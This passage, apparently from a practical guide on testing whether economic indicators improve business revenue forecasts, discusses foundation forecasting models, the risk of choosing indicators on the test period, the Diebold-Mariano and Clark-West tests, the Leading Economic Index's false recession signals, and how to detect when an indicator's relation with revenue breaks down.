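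Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) also found in *t0* that outside inputs help much more when their future values are known. Such inputs raised the model's score by 6.3 points on the 30 tasks that included inputs known in advance, but by only 2.7 points on tasks with past values alone. The gains were largest where an input plausibly drives the series being forecast.

Little of this evidence comes from data like the team's. Of the 96 datasets in fev-bench, only four are quarterly and seven are monthly. Ansari and colleagues advise users with short monthly or quarterly histories to compare Chronos-2 with statistical methods, which may be just as good. They also report that accuracy drops with fewer than about ten observations.

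Their own test on German consumer prices is closer to a business's problem. They forecast prices for 110 groups of products 3 and 12 months ahead, with test periods from 2021 to 2025. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as ARIMA and ETS when it forecast each group separately, but it beat both on most groups when it forecast related ones together, such as different kinds of food. The extra information was the past prices of similar products, not GDP or share prices. Inflation also surged during the test period, so many prices rose together. A company with dozens of product lines might also benefit from forecasting them jointly.

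### Inputs known in advance

The large gains in these benchmarks come mostly from inputs whose future values, unlike those of economic indicators, the forecaster knows or can forecast well. A retailer knows when Christmas falls and when its own promotions will run, but not what next year's unemployment rate will be.

Of the 42 fev-bench tasks with outside inputs, 16 are about energy and 17 about retail. The earlier Chronos-2 report shows, for each of these two groups, the task where the inputs helped most. The inputs for German electricity prices were forecasts of the next day's demand and of solar and wind generation. Those for weekly sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann were past customer numbers and advance information on promotions, holidays and store openings. Without these inputs, the Rossmann forecast was almost a flat line.

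The evidence for TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tabular data to forecasting, has the same limitation. *From Tables to Time* (2025) lists 13 tasks with inputs known in advance, ten about electricity and three about an online grocer. Gains on tasks like these are good evidence for adding a promotion calendar, but almost no evidence on whether adding GDP helps.

Walmart's 2014 sales forecasting competition on the website Kaggle, which Shchur and colleagues cite, gave competitors both economic indicators (unemployment and consumer prices) and data on holidays and price reductions. A model with all of these could easily beat one with past sales alone just because its inputs identified the week of Thanksgiving. To find out whether unemployment helped, a competitor would have to compare a model that included holidays and price reductions with the same model with unemployment added. Unemployment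 also changes slowly, so a few years of weekly data cover few independent changes in it.

*Impact of Exogenous Variables on AI/ML Predictive Algorithm Prophet* (Rocke and Zhang, 2024) reports large gains for consumer goods, but its headline results are weak evidence. Rocke and Zhang tried ten economic, health, climate and political variables on 36 products sold in the Indian subcontinent. MAPE fell by "as much as" 41%, the best result from up to 360 combinations of product and variable. They report a fall of up to 143% after further tuning. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they must have calculated this figure some other way.

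The team should include anything it knows in advance, such as a price rise announced for January, in both of the forecasts it compares, as with its order data. Otherwise, it could mistake an improvement that came from knowing about the price rise for one that came from adding GDP.

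## Testing whether the indicator helped

The team now has two ways to forecast equipment sales, one with capacity utilisation and one without. It can apply both to past quarters and compare their errors. But a useless indicator can easily reduce the error by luck over a few years, and if the team picks the indicator because it did well in the test, a good result is almost guaranteed. The team therefore has to make most of its choices before it sees any test results.

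### Running the comparison

The team first chooses a benchmark by comparing the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing and ARIMA on quarters 1 to 16 and keeping the most accurate. A weak benchmark makes any indicator look more useful than it is, as Holt-Winters did in the tyre supplier study. If the model with the indicator is of a different type from the benchmark, the team should also run that model without the indicator, to see whether any gain comes from the indicator or from the change of model.

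Next, before calculating any errors for quarters 17 to 24, the team writes down the indicator, its lead, the model, the error measure and the horizon that matters most. If it has already used correlations over all 24 quarters to choose between its six candidates, the last eight quarters are no longer a clean test. If the team chooses indicators with an automated technique such as LASSO, it can rerun the selection at every forecast date, using only the data available then. The test then covers the whole method, including any bad choices of indicator.

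The team then runs the rolling-origin test for both models, using only the figures available on each forecast date, and saves every forecast. It compares the models' errors separately for each horizon, because a combined figure can hide a loss four quarters ahead behind a gain two quarters ahead. Any comparison between horizons must also cover the same quarters. The eight forecasts made one quarter ahead cover quarters 17 to 24, but the five made four quarters ahead cover only quarters 20 to 24. If quarter 18 was unusually hard to predict, the shorter horizon will look worse for that reason alone.

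Testing six candidate indicators at four horizons means 24 comparisons. If none of the candidates is useful and the comparisons are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. The team should therefore name its main horizon in advance and treat results at the other horizons as secondary.

### Choosing indicators on the test period

*Optimizing Sales Forecasts through Automated Integration of Market Indicators* (Döring, Grumbach and Reusch, 2024) reports that economic indicators significantly improved demand forecasts for a German maker of cleaning supplies. The paper's best method chose the indicators using the same 12 months of data used to test them.

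One study forecast monthly demand for three products, with 48 series from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, as possible inputs. It used two models: SARIMAX, which is ARIMA with seasonal terms and outside inputs, and NeuralProphet, which adds together a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of past values and outside inputs. Each model was fitted to 64 months of data and again to only the last 28, then used to forecast May 2021 to April 2022. With three products, two models and two training periods, this gave 12 forecasts without indicators to compare with those that used them.

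The researchers chose indicators in four ways. They picked series that correlated strongly with demand, used LASSO, selected 18 series by hand, and ran a stepwise search that added whichever series reduced the error most. The table shows the mean absolute error, with a dash where LASSO chose no indicators:

| Model | Product | Months of history | No indicators | Correlation | LASSO | By hand | Stepwise |
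|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 1 | 64 | 6.35 | 7.38 | 13.52 | 13.99 | 5.64 |
| SARIMAX | 1 | 28 | 14.08 | 26.47 | 15.38 | 18.11 | 5.94 |
| SARIMAX | 2 | 64 | 5.66 | 6.37 | 5.05 | 7.37 | 2.83 |
| SARIMAX | 2 | 28 | 16.84 | 5.78 | 4.98 | 8.73 | 2.63 |
| SARIMAX | 3 | 64 | 15.43 | 11.73 | – | 10.67 | 6.35 |
| SARIMAX | 3 | 28 | 16.16 | 10.62 | 23.38 | 26.97 | 4.22 |
| NeuralProphet | 1 | 64 | 11.14 | 14.11 | 14.55 | 10.13 | 9.16 |
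| NeuralProphet | 1 | 28 | 13.65 | 11.60 | 13.60 | 16.10 | 9.09 |
| NeuralProphet | 2 | 64 | 3.75 | 4.78 | 5.73 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| NeuralProphet | 2 | 28 | 9.08 | 7.02 | 6.29 | 16.07 | 3.36 |
| NeuralProphet | 3 | 64 | 17.53 | 19.28 | – | 28.30 | 8.14 |
| NeuralProphet | 3 | 28 | 9.06 | 11.24 | 28.79 | 18.23 | 8.49 |
| Forecasts improved | | | | 5 of 12 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Stepwise selection improved every forecast and cut the average SARIMAX error by 63%, but at each step it compared the candidates by their errors over May 2021 to April 2022, which was also the test period. It tried all 48 series, then the best one with each of the other 47, and so on, for a total of 1,176 combinations for each row of the table. If all 48 series were useless and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of reducing the error in those 12 months, the probability that at least one would do so is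 99.4%.

Döring and colleagues recognise the risk of overfitting and say they used an out-of-sample error to avoid it. They estimated the models' coefficients without the test months, but they used those months to choose the indicators.

The other three methods chose indicators without using the forecast errors in the test months, so their results are a better guide to what indicators could add. They improved 13 of the 34 forecasts (38%) to which they added at least one indicator. One of those improvements reduced the error only from 13.65 to 13.60, which is too small to show that the indicators helped. NeuralProphet's error for product 3 changed by more than that, from 17.53 to 17.31, even though LASSO chose no indicators for it.

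The SARIMAX benchmark was also weak. The researchers tuned its settings on out-of-sample error too, and chose a model with 62 past values and no seasonal terms. That is almost one coefficient for each of the 64 months of history, and more than two per month in the shorter version. They did not test exponential smoothing. The 12 rows cover only three products in a single year, which included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are not independent tests.

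A separate selection period would have avoided the main problem. With 64 months of history, the researchers could have fitted the models up to April 2020 and chosen the indicators by their errors from May 2020 to April 2021. They could then have refitted the models with those indicators to all 64 months and forecast the test year once. An indicator that did well by luck in the selection year would have had no advantage in the test year.

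Setting aside a year to select the indicators uses up data. The 28-month version would have had only 16 months left for the first fit, and the selection year would have fallen in the pandemic. A later test year might have worked better. The researchers downloaded the indicators in September 2023, 17 months after their test ended, so they could have tested the chosen indicators on later sales if the company had supplied the sales figures.

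### How many test periods are needed

Even a clean test needs far more data than most businesses have. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally accurate in the long run. He then calculated how far apart their mean squared errors could be by chance. The table shows the ratio that chance exceeds only 5% of the time when the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and neither series of errors is correlated with its own past. The last three columns translate the ratios:

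| Test periods | Ratio of mean squared errors | Required fall in mean squared error | Required fall in root mean squared error | Years of quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.69 | 41% | 23% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 29% | 16% | 5 |
| 40 | 1.27 | 21% | 11% | 10 |
| 80 | 1.18 | 15% | 8% | 20 |
| 160 | 1.12 | 11% | 6% | 40 |

These years are in addition to the quarters needed to fit the first model. The team has only eight test quarters at its shortest horizon, and Microsoft's one-year test had four.

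The more similar the two forecasts' errors are, the smaller the gain needed to show that the indicator helped. A strike or a lost contract causes nearly the same miss in both forecasts, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. With 20 test periods and a correlation of 0.9 between the two forecasts' errors, the mean squared error without the indicator has to be 1.41 times the mean squared error with it. If the correlation is only 0.5, the required ratio rises to 1.96, so the indicator would have to cut the mean squared error by almost half. The required ratio also rises when errors persist from one period to the next. If the correlation between the forecasts' errors is 0.9 and each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the ratio is 1.52.

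When two forecasts differ only by one indicator, the similarity of their errors depends on the indicator's partial correlation, r. In the earlier notation, the univariate error is e = bu + v, where v is the error that remains once the indicator is included. The correlation between e and v is √(1 − r²), which is 0.9 when r is 0.44 and 0.95 when r is 0.3. A weaker indicator can therefore pass the test with a smaller gain in accuracy, but its actual gain shrinks faster than the gain required.

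At r = 0.3, adding the indicator reduces the mean squared error by 9% if the team knows the coefficient. The team would need about 113 test quarters, or 28 years, for a gain of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. At r = 0.5, it would need about 36 quarters, or nine years. A useful indicator will therefore usually fail a significance test on a few years of data, so a failed test is weak evidence that the indicator doesn't help.

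Ashley advises setting aside at least 40 to 80 periods for testing, and more if the two forecasts' errors are not strongly correlated. He also warns against trusting a significant result from a short test. In one of his examples, two models forecast US wheat consumption over 16 quarters, one using wheat prices in Kansas City and the other using prices in Chicago. Their errors had a correlation of 0.99, and the Kansas City model's mean squared error was 19% lower, a difference that was significant at the 5% level.

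But both models made a very large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage fell to 15% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The team should plot the errors quarter by quarter before running any test, since one unusual quarter can easily determine the result.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual way to judge whether a difference in accuracy could be chance is a test from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. Let e₁ be the error of the forecast without the indicator and e₂ the error of the forecast with it. For each quarter, the team calculates

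d = e₁² − e₂²

A positive d means the indicator helped in that quarter. The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error. The test also works with other measures of error, so a team that has chosen absolute percentage errors can use those instead of squared errors.

In this invented example, the errors are in millions of dollars. The last column is for the Clark-West test, described below.

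| Quarter | Error without indicator | Error with indicator | d | Clark-West value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 18 | −3 | −5 | −16 | −12 |
| 19 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 20 | −7 | −5 | 24 | 28 |
| 21 | 2 | 5 | −21 | −12 |
| 22 | −4 | −1 | 15 | 24 |
| 23 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| 24 | 1 | −3 | −8 | 8 |
| Average | | | 6.25 | 13.25 |

The indicator reduced the mean squared error by 25%, from 25.5 to 19.25. The values of d have a standard deviation of 18.2, so the standard error of their average is 18.2/√8, or 6.4, and the test statistic is 0.97. With eight quarters, the statistic would have to exceed about 1.9 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for an improvement. If the two methods were equally accurate, a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time.

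Forecasts for a year ahead need a larger standard error, because those made in neighbouring quarters overlap and the same unexpected event can affect several of them. The standard formula adds the covariances between neighbouring values of d, but it is unreliable in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe a common correction, which multiplies the statistic by

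√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

where n is the number of forecasts and h the horizon. For the team's five forecasts made four quarters ahead, this comes to 0.28, so the correction removes nearly three-quarters of the statistic.

The formula sometimes gives a negative variance, in which case the test statistic cannot be calculated. Harvey and colleagues found that, for forecasts six periods ahead, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. For forecasts several periods ahead, they got the best results from a different variance estimate, which is always positive, combined with stricter critical values.

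Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, show how much the standard error can matter even with 40 quarters of data. They compared professional forecasts of US unemployment in the current quarter with a forecast of no change, for 2007 to 2016. The ordinary test statistic was 2.83, apparently strong evidence for the professionals. But the values of d had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next. Allowing for this reduced the statistic to 1.81, which was not significant by their stricter standard.

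### The Clark-West correction

The Diebold-Mariano test can easily miss a real relation between an indicator and revenue, because the larger model has to estimate an extra coefficient. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose a correction for comparisons in which one model is the same as the other plus extra inputs. It starts from the identity

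e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(e₁ − e₂) − (e₁ − e₂)²

If the indicator is useless, the difference between the two forecasts is noise unrelated to e₁. The first term on the right then averages about zero, while the second always counts against the larger model unless the two forecasts are identical. The larger model should therefore do slightly worse on average, so equal accuracy is a sign that the indicator contains some information.

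Clark and West add the squared difference between the two forecasts back to d:

d + (e₁ − e₂)²

The team then divides the average by its standard error, as before. A statistic above 1.645 is significant at roughly the 5% level. In the example, the average rises from 6.25 to 13.25 and the statistic from 0.97 to 2.20, so the same eight quarters now give a significant result. The team should still be cautious with so few quarters, because Clark and West's simulations used at least 40 forecasts.

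In those simulations, when the extra inputs were useless, an ordinary test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time typically gave them less than 1% of the time, while the corrected test gave them about 8% of the time. A test that gives so few false alarms also misses most real relations. In a simulation based on monthly share returns, the extra input did reduce the mean squared error, by about 5%. With 360 forecasts, or 30 years of monthly forecasts, the ordinary test detected the relation 3% of the time and the corrected test 19%, so even the corrected test would usually have missed a gain this small.

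The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the forecasts were more accurate with the indicator, after counting the error added by badly estimated coefficients. The Clark-West test checks only whether the indicator contains information about revenue that the smaller model lacks. An indicator with a partial correlation of 0.15 does contain such information, but a team with 24 quarters of data would forecast worse with it than without it.

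Clark and West's own example shows the difference. They forecast US GDP growth for 80 quarters, from 1985 to 2004, first from the previous quarter's growth alone and then with an index of national economic activity added. When they fitted the models to a moving window of 67 quarters, adding the index made the forecasts slightly less accurate, raising the mean squared error from 3.89 to 3.93. Yet the corrected statistic was 2.07, good evidence that the index contained useful information.

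The Diebold-Mariano test is the relevant one for choosing between the two forecasts for next year's budget. If the Clark-West result is good but the indicator has not improved accuracy, the team has reason to keep the indicator under review or to average the two forecasts.

### Pooling segments and regions

A company with too few quarters of data can pool segments or regions that respond to the same indicator and estimate one coefficient for all of them. If ten regions each have 24 quarters, the estimate uses 240 observations instead of 24. This works well if the regions respond similarly, but a region that responds very differently may get a worse forecast than it would from its own data.

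In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) found that pooled coefficients reduced the average squared error of house price forecasts for 362 US metropolitan areas by 8% compared with separate models for each area. Pooling was riskier for 187 categories of consumer prices. Of all the methods tested, the pooled model was the least accurate for 40% of the categories and the separate models for 44%.

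A compromise between separate and pooled models did better in both cases. One version, empirical Bayes, moves each coefficient towards the group average, and moves it further when the coefficients seem to differ little across the group. It was more accurate than separate models for over 90% of the metropolitan areas and 98% of the price categories. A company could do something similar by averaging a region's own coefficient with the pooled one. If a one-point rise in utilisation adds 1.4% to sales in the region's data and 0.6% in the pooled data, the company would use 1.0%.

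Pooling can also make the accuracy test more powerful, but less than the number of regions suggests. A recession or a company-wide price rise can affect the errors in every region at once. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) gives the global financial crisis as an example of such a shared shock. If each pair of regions has a correlation of ρ between their values of d, n regions are worth only

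n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten regions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. Eight quarters of results from all ten regions are then worth about 15 independent results, not 80. Even a thousand regions would be worth no more than two independent ones.

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, allow for this simply by averaging d across all the units at each date and then applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the averages. If d in one quarter is 12, 6 and −3 in three regions, the team enters a single value of 5 for that quarter. It still has only eight observations, but each is less noisy than a single region's result. Using percentage errors keeps the largest region from dominating the average. In Qu and colleagues' simulations, many tests that did not properly allow for such dependence showed differences far too often.

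### Monthly data and prior evidence

If the company records monthly revenue, its six years of history contain 72 observations. After using the first 48 months for the initial fit, the team could test 24 one-month-ahead forecasts instead of eight one-quarter-ahead forecasts. But monthly revenue is noisier, because a delay of a few days can push a shipment into the next month. Monthly figures also help less with year-ahead forecasts, since two such forecasts made a month apart share 11 of their 12 months. Monthly data also covers no more recessions than quarterly data, because both span the same six years.

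When the team cannot tell from its own data whether an indicator helped, it has to rely partly on what it knew before the test. Suppose one in three indicators with a good economic rationale is useful, and the test detects 30% of the useful ones and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. An indicator that passes then has a 75% chance of being useful. One that fails still has a 27% chance, not much less than the 33% before the test. If the indicator came from a blind search in which only one series in 100 is useful, passing the same test on new data raises its chance to only 6%.

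The team can also use prior evidence to improve its estimate of the coefficient. Suppose it estimates from its own data that a one-point rise in utilisation adds 1.0% to sales, with a standard error of 0.6. The estimate from similar businesses is 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.3 that allows for differences between the businesses. If the team weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, the combined estimate is 0.52%. The outside evidence gets four times the weight because its standard error is half as large. Evidence from a different kind of business should have a larger standard error and therefore less weight.

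Whichever forecast the team uses, it can save both the one with the indicator and the one without it from now on, dating each and leaving it unchanged. This adds only four results a year at each horizon, but nobody can have chosen the indicator to fit them.

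## Checking that the relation lasts

An indicator that improved the team's forecasts over the past eight quarters may not improve them over the next eight. The team's history is too short to tell how often this happens, but economists have tested indicators on decades of data for whole economies. Their results matter to a business because forecasters usually add share prices to a revenue forecast on the assumption that they predict the economy, which drives revenue. If share prices do not reliably predict the economy, the case for adding them is weak. How well an indicator predicts GDP matters less if it is directly linked to sales, as freight volumes are to sales of truck tyres.

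### The Leading Economic Index

The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index combines ten monthly series. According to the Conference Board (2026), it turns around seven months before the US economy does.

| Area | Components |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Weekly hours; new orders for consumer goods and materials; new orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft; an index of new orders from a survey of purchasing managers |
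| Jobs | New claims for unemployment insurance |
| Housing | Building permits |
| Consumers | Expectations for business conditions |
| Finance | Share prices (S&P 500); an index of credit conditions; the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates |

The Conference Board scales each component by its usual volatility. Otherwise share prices, which can move by 5% in a month, would outweigh factory hours, which barely move. Four of the ten components describe manufacturing, a small part of the US economy, so the index may suit a maker of industrial equipment better than a software company.

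### The index as first published

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested an earlier version of the index, which the US Commerce Department compiled at the time. They forecast industrial production from its own past values, then added past values of the index. The index looked useful when they used the latest revised figures, but its performance deteriorated substantially when they used only the figures that forecasters had on each date.

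Part of the difference comes from ordinary revisions to the component series, and the rest from changes to the index itself. Its compilers have replaced components that stopped working and recalculated earlier years with the new ones, which they chose knowing when the recessions had happened. Testing the revised index on those years repeats the mistake of choosing indicators on the test period. In 2012, for example, the Conference Board replaced the money supply with its index of credit conditions. If today's index were tested on the 2008 financial crisis, the result would partly reflect a component that was not in the index at the time.

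Even copying the index into a spreadsheet can go wrong, because the Conference Board recalculates the whole history once a year. The Conference Board's *Conference Board LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX APRIL 2026* (2026) gives 97.4 for April, but a month later the figure for April was 99.2. Fed Prime Rate's *Leading Economic Index for August 2025* (2025), part of a website that collects the monthly readings, lists 101.3 for May 2024 and 102.9 for June. That is a rise of 1.6%, but the Conference Board reported a slight fall that month. The list probably mixes figures from before and after a recalculation. A team that adds each new reading to an old download will make the same mistake.

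### Asset prices in seven countries

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, ran a much broader test. They collected quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with up to 38 indicators per country. Most were asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They forecast output growth and inflation, each from its own past values, then added one indicator at a time and compared the errors in two periods, 1971 to 1984 and 1985 to 1999.

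Some indicators beat the univariate forecast in some countries and periods, but an indicator's success in the first period was largely unrelated to its success in the second. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, for example, forecast US output well in the first period and poorly in the second. Suppose a third of the indicators had beaten the univariate forecast in each period. If success in one period were unrelated to success in the other, only one indicator in nine would have succeeded in both.

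Granger's test, run on the data used to fit the models, was little help in picking indicators whose predictive power would last. Averaging the forecasts from many indicators worked better, and usually beat the univariate forecast even though the individual forecasts were unstable. This is another reason to average by default.

Given these results, if adding share prices had improved Gajewar and Bansal's forecasts at Microsoft for fiscal 2015, that would have been weak evidence that share prices would help in fiscal 2020.

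### False alarms since 2022

The Conference Board's rule signals a recession when the index has fallen over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.3% and no more than half of its components have improved.

Moeller reports in *U.S. Index of Leading Economic Indicators Continues to Decline in October* that by October 2022 the index had fallen for eight months in a row, while the Conference Board's index of current conditions was still rising. The recession signal lasted until early 2024, but no recession came, as the Conference Board later wrote. GDP grew by 2.8% in 2024.

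A second false alarm followed in 2025, and a small revision changed when it began. In May of that year, the Conference Board put the index for April at 99.4, down from 101.4 in October. The fall was 3.9% at an annual rate, too small for a recession signal. In June it revised April's figure to 99.1, which made the fall 4.5%, and in July it counted April as the first of three months in a row with a signal. A forecaster who looks at the revised data today will find a warning in April that nobody had when the April figures first came out.

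The signal was still on in July 2025, although the Conference Board itself was not forecasting a recession. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter and by 2.1% in 2025 as a whole.

The index has since recovered a little. In August, the Conference Board (2026) reported a 0.2% rise over six months, the first such rise in more than four years. The Conference Board (2026) then reported a 0.1% fall for August, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026) reports no change for September. The index fell again in October, according to Tradingsat's *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre*. Meanwhile, GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 4% between July and September.

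Share prices have often moved differently from the other components. In August 2025, only share prices and the credit index supported the index. In May 2026, the index rose entirely because of its financial components, especially share prices, while consumer expectations pulled it down. Since the economy kept growing, share prices were a better guide in those months than the index as a whole. But in October 2022 they were among the components pointing towards a recession, and none followed. A team that picked the best component after either episode would have had little reason to expect it to stay the best.

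### Company formation in the United Kingdom

Galanakis and Savagar (2026), in *Tracking the Economy through Firm Creation*, report a more encouraging result. Their indicator is the number of companies that register each month with Companies House, the official UK register. Companies House releases its data daily, so forecasters get the latest figure quickly. New companies often take months to start trading and hiring, so there is good reason to expect registrations to lead employment. Registrations may also rise because founders expect better times, in which case existing companies would probably hire more too.

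In 140 months of data, growth in registrations had a clear relation to employment growth a year later, but not to employment growth in the same month or six months later. When annual growth in registrations was one standard deviation (14.5 percentage points) higher, annual employment growth 12 months later was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points higher.

Galanakis and Savagar also ran an out-of-sample test. They forecast employment and output from their own latest growth, then added growth in registrations. The table shows the resulting reduction in root mean squared error, with a negative figure where the error increased:

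| Series forecast | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, annual growth | 4.7% | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Employment, monthly growth | −0.9% | −1.1% | 2.9% |
| Output, annual growth | −50.8% | −168.8% | −12.8% |
| Output, monthly growth | 0.0% | −9.1% | −0.3% |

Reducing the forecast error by 21.5% would normally require a partial correlation of about 0.62, but the estimated effect of registrations is much weaker. A change of one standard deviation in registrations growth moves employment growth by about a fifth of its standard deviation. If current employment growth is a poor predictor of growth a year later, the partial correlation is only about 0.2, which would reduce the error by 2%. The coefficient in the 12-month forecasting equation is also not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

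The pandemic probably explains the discrepancy. The 16 months from March 2020 to June 2021 account for about three-quarters of the variation in annual employment growth, so the comparison depends heavily on how well each model forecast those months. The same months may also explain the very poor results for output, which fell by more than 20% in a single month. Galanakis and Savagar do not report the forecasting test with the pandemic months excluded. A British company that sells payroll software or work clothes still has good reason to try registrations as an indicator, but it should not expect an improvement of 21.5%.

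Consumer confidence also seems to be more useful for forecasting a year ahead than a month ahead. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the official US index in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*. It added almost nothing to forecasts of next month's home building, vehicle sales and spending on durable goods, but it reduced the error for durable goods by 5.4% at twelve months ahead.

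That gain corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.32, and it comes from models fitted to data going back to 1979. With only 24 quarters to estimate the coefficient, the gain would shrink to about 3%. A single furniture maker would probably gain even less.

### How a relation breaks

A policy change can alter what an indicator means. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates usually narrows before a recession, partly because investors expect the central bank to cut rates. But the central bank can also narrow the gap by buying large amounts of long-term bonds, even when no one expects a recession. A rise in new unemployment claims usually signals weaker sales for a retailer, but in 2020, US government payments raised household incomes while millions of people were losing their jobs, and sales of many goods rose sharply.

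Growth can also shift to different parts of the economy. In August 2026, the Conference Board expected business investment in AI to drive US growth, while the cost of living held back spending by lower- and middle-income households. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) describes a similar split, with strong GDP growth, weaker employment figures and almost no growth in inflation-adjusted retail sales over two months. A restaurant supplier that had estimated its GDP coefficient in years when consumer spending drove growth would now forecast too much revenue.

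A change in the company's sales mix can also change the relation. Suppose each extra point of capacity utilisation adds 0.8% to the segment's equipment sales and nothing to its maintenance revenue. When equipment makes up 60% of the segment's revenue, the effect on the total is 0.48%. If customers move to maintenance contracts and equipment's share falls to 40%, the effect falls to 0.32%, even though equipment buyers are behaving as before. Forecasting equipment and maintenance separately avoids this problem.

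Finally, the indicator itself can change while keeping the same name. The Conference Board can replace a component of its index, and a statistical office can redefine an industry. The S&P 500 gives larger companies more weight, so when a few of them grow much faster than the rest, it increasingly reflects their prospects instead of those of the team's customers.

### Noticing a break

The team can re-estimate the indicator's coefficient each quarter on the latest 12 quarters and plot the results. These rolling coefficients will move around a lot even if the true relation is stable. Suppose the estimate from all 24 quarters is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. An estimate from 12 quarters then has a standard error of about 0.57, and the difference between the estimates from the first and second halves has a standard error of about 0.8. A fall from 1.2 in the first half to 0.4 in the second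 is therefore only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

Searching for the date when a coefficient changed makes a false discovery more likely, because the team will choose the date with the largest difference. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that, to allow for this, the difference in a single coefficient must be about three standard errors, instead of the usual two, to count as evidence of a change.

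A more direct check uses the forecasts the team has saved. Each quarter, it adds the difference in squared errors from the Diebold-Mariano test to a running total. The total rises while the indicator is helping and falls while it is hurting. In the earlier invented example, it reached 58 in quarter 23 and ended at 50 in quarter 24. Suppose the next two years go as follows:

| Quarter | Difference in squared errors | Running total |
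|---|---|---|
| 25 | −12 | 38 |
| 26 | 9 | 47 |
| 27 | −20 | 27 |
| 28 | −5 | 22 |
| 29 | 15 | 37 |
| 30 | −11 | 26 |
| 31 | −15 | 11 |
| 32 | 5 | 16 |

The total is still positive, so the indicator has reduced the squared error over all 16 quarters. A team that looked only at the overall average would keep the indicator. The plot would show that the whole gain came in the first two years and that most of it has since been lost. Even so, the average loss over the last eight quarters is less than one standard error from zero, so the team can't be sure that the relation has broken.

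A rule for dropping the indicator should be in place before the losses start, because whoever proposed the indicator will usually be able to explain a bad year. One simple rule is to drop it if its forecast was worse than the univariate one in at least six of the last eight quarters. The rule is easy to follow but slow to detect a break. Even an indicator with a partial correlation of 0.5 gives the better forecast in only about 59% of quarters. If the relation then disappears and the team keeps using the old coefficient, the share falls to about 42%. Assuming independent quarters, the rule would work as follows over eight quarters:

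| State of the relation | Chance that the rule drops the indicator |
|---|---|
| Intact, partial correlation of 0.5 | 6% |
| Gone, old coefficient still in use | 27% |

If the team applies the rule every quarter, both chances grow over time. A stricter rule would drop fewer good indicators but keep bad ones even longer.

Fitting the model only to recent data means an indicator needs a stronger relation with revenue to improve the forecast. With 12 quarters instead of 24, the break-even partial correlation rises from 0.21 to 0.30, so the team would have to drop many indicators whose relation with revenue had not changed.

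The team can sensibly compromise by acting in stages. If the running total has fallen over the last eight quarters, the team can average the two forecasts. If the total falls for another year, the team can go back to the univariate forecast. When there is a known cause, such as a redefined series or a large change in what the company sells, the team should drop the indicator or refit the model at once. It can keep calculating the indicator forecast in the background in case the relation returns.

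### Forecasting turning points

Supporters of leading indicators can reply that average accuracy is the wrong standard. A univariate forecast does well while the economy grows steadily, when the business has little need for a warning. An indicator that adds nothing in 20 ordinary quarters could still be worth using if it warns of one recession early enough for the company to cut its orders and keep more cash.

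This is a reasonable argument, but there are very few recessions to test it on. The Conference Board's charts show nine US recessions since 1960. One began with the pandemic, which no economic indicator could have predicted. Galanakis and Savagar's chart shows company registrations falling before both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, but the second fall must have been a coincidence. Even if an indicator had predicted all eight of the other recessions, its true success rate could be as low as about 69%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The team's own 24 quarters begin in October 2020 and contain no US recession.

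False alarms also make forecasts less accurate. In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked that share prices had predicted nine of the last five recessions, meaning that they sometimes fell without a recession following. Suppose a recession lowers the team's revenue by 11% for two quarters, and the team cuts its forecast by 11% whenever the indicator signals one. If the signal is right, the cut removes 121 (11 squared) from the expected squared error in each of the two quarters. If the signal is wrong and lasts for six quarters, the cut adds 121 in each of the six, which cancels the benefit of three correct warnings.

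A cut smaller than the full 11% is less risky. If the team thinks a signal means a 40% chance of recession, the cut that minimises the expected squared error is 40% of 11%, or 4.4%. Cutting the full 11% would give a larger expected squared error than ignoring the signal, because the chance of recession is below 50%.

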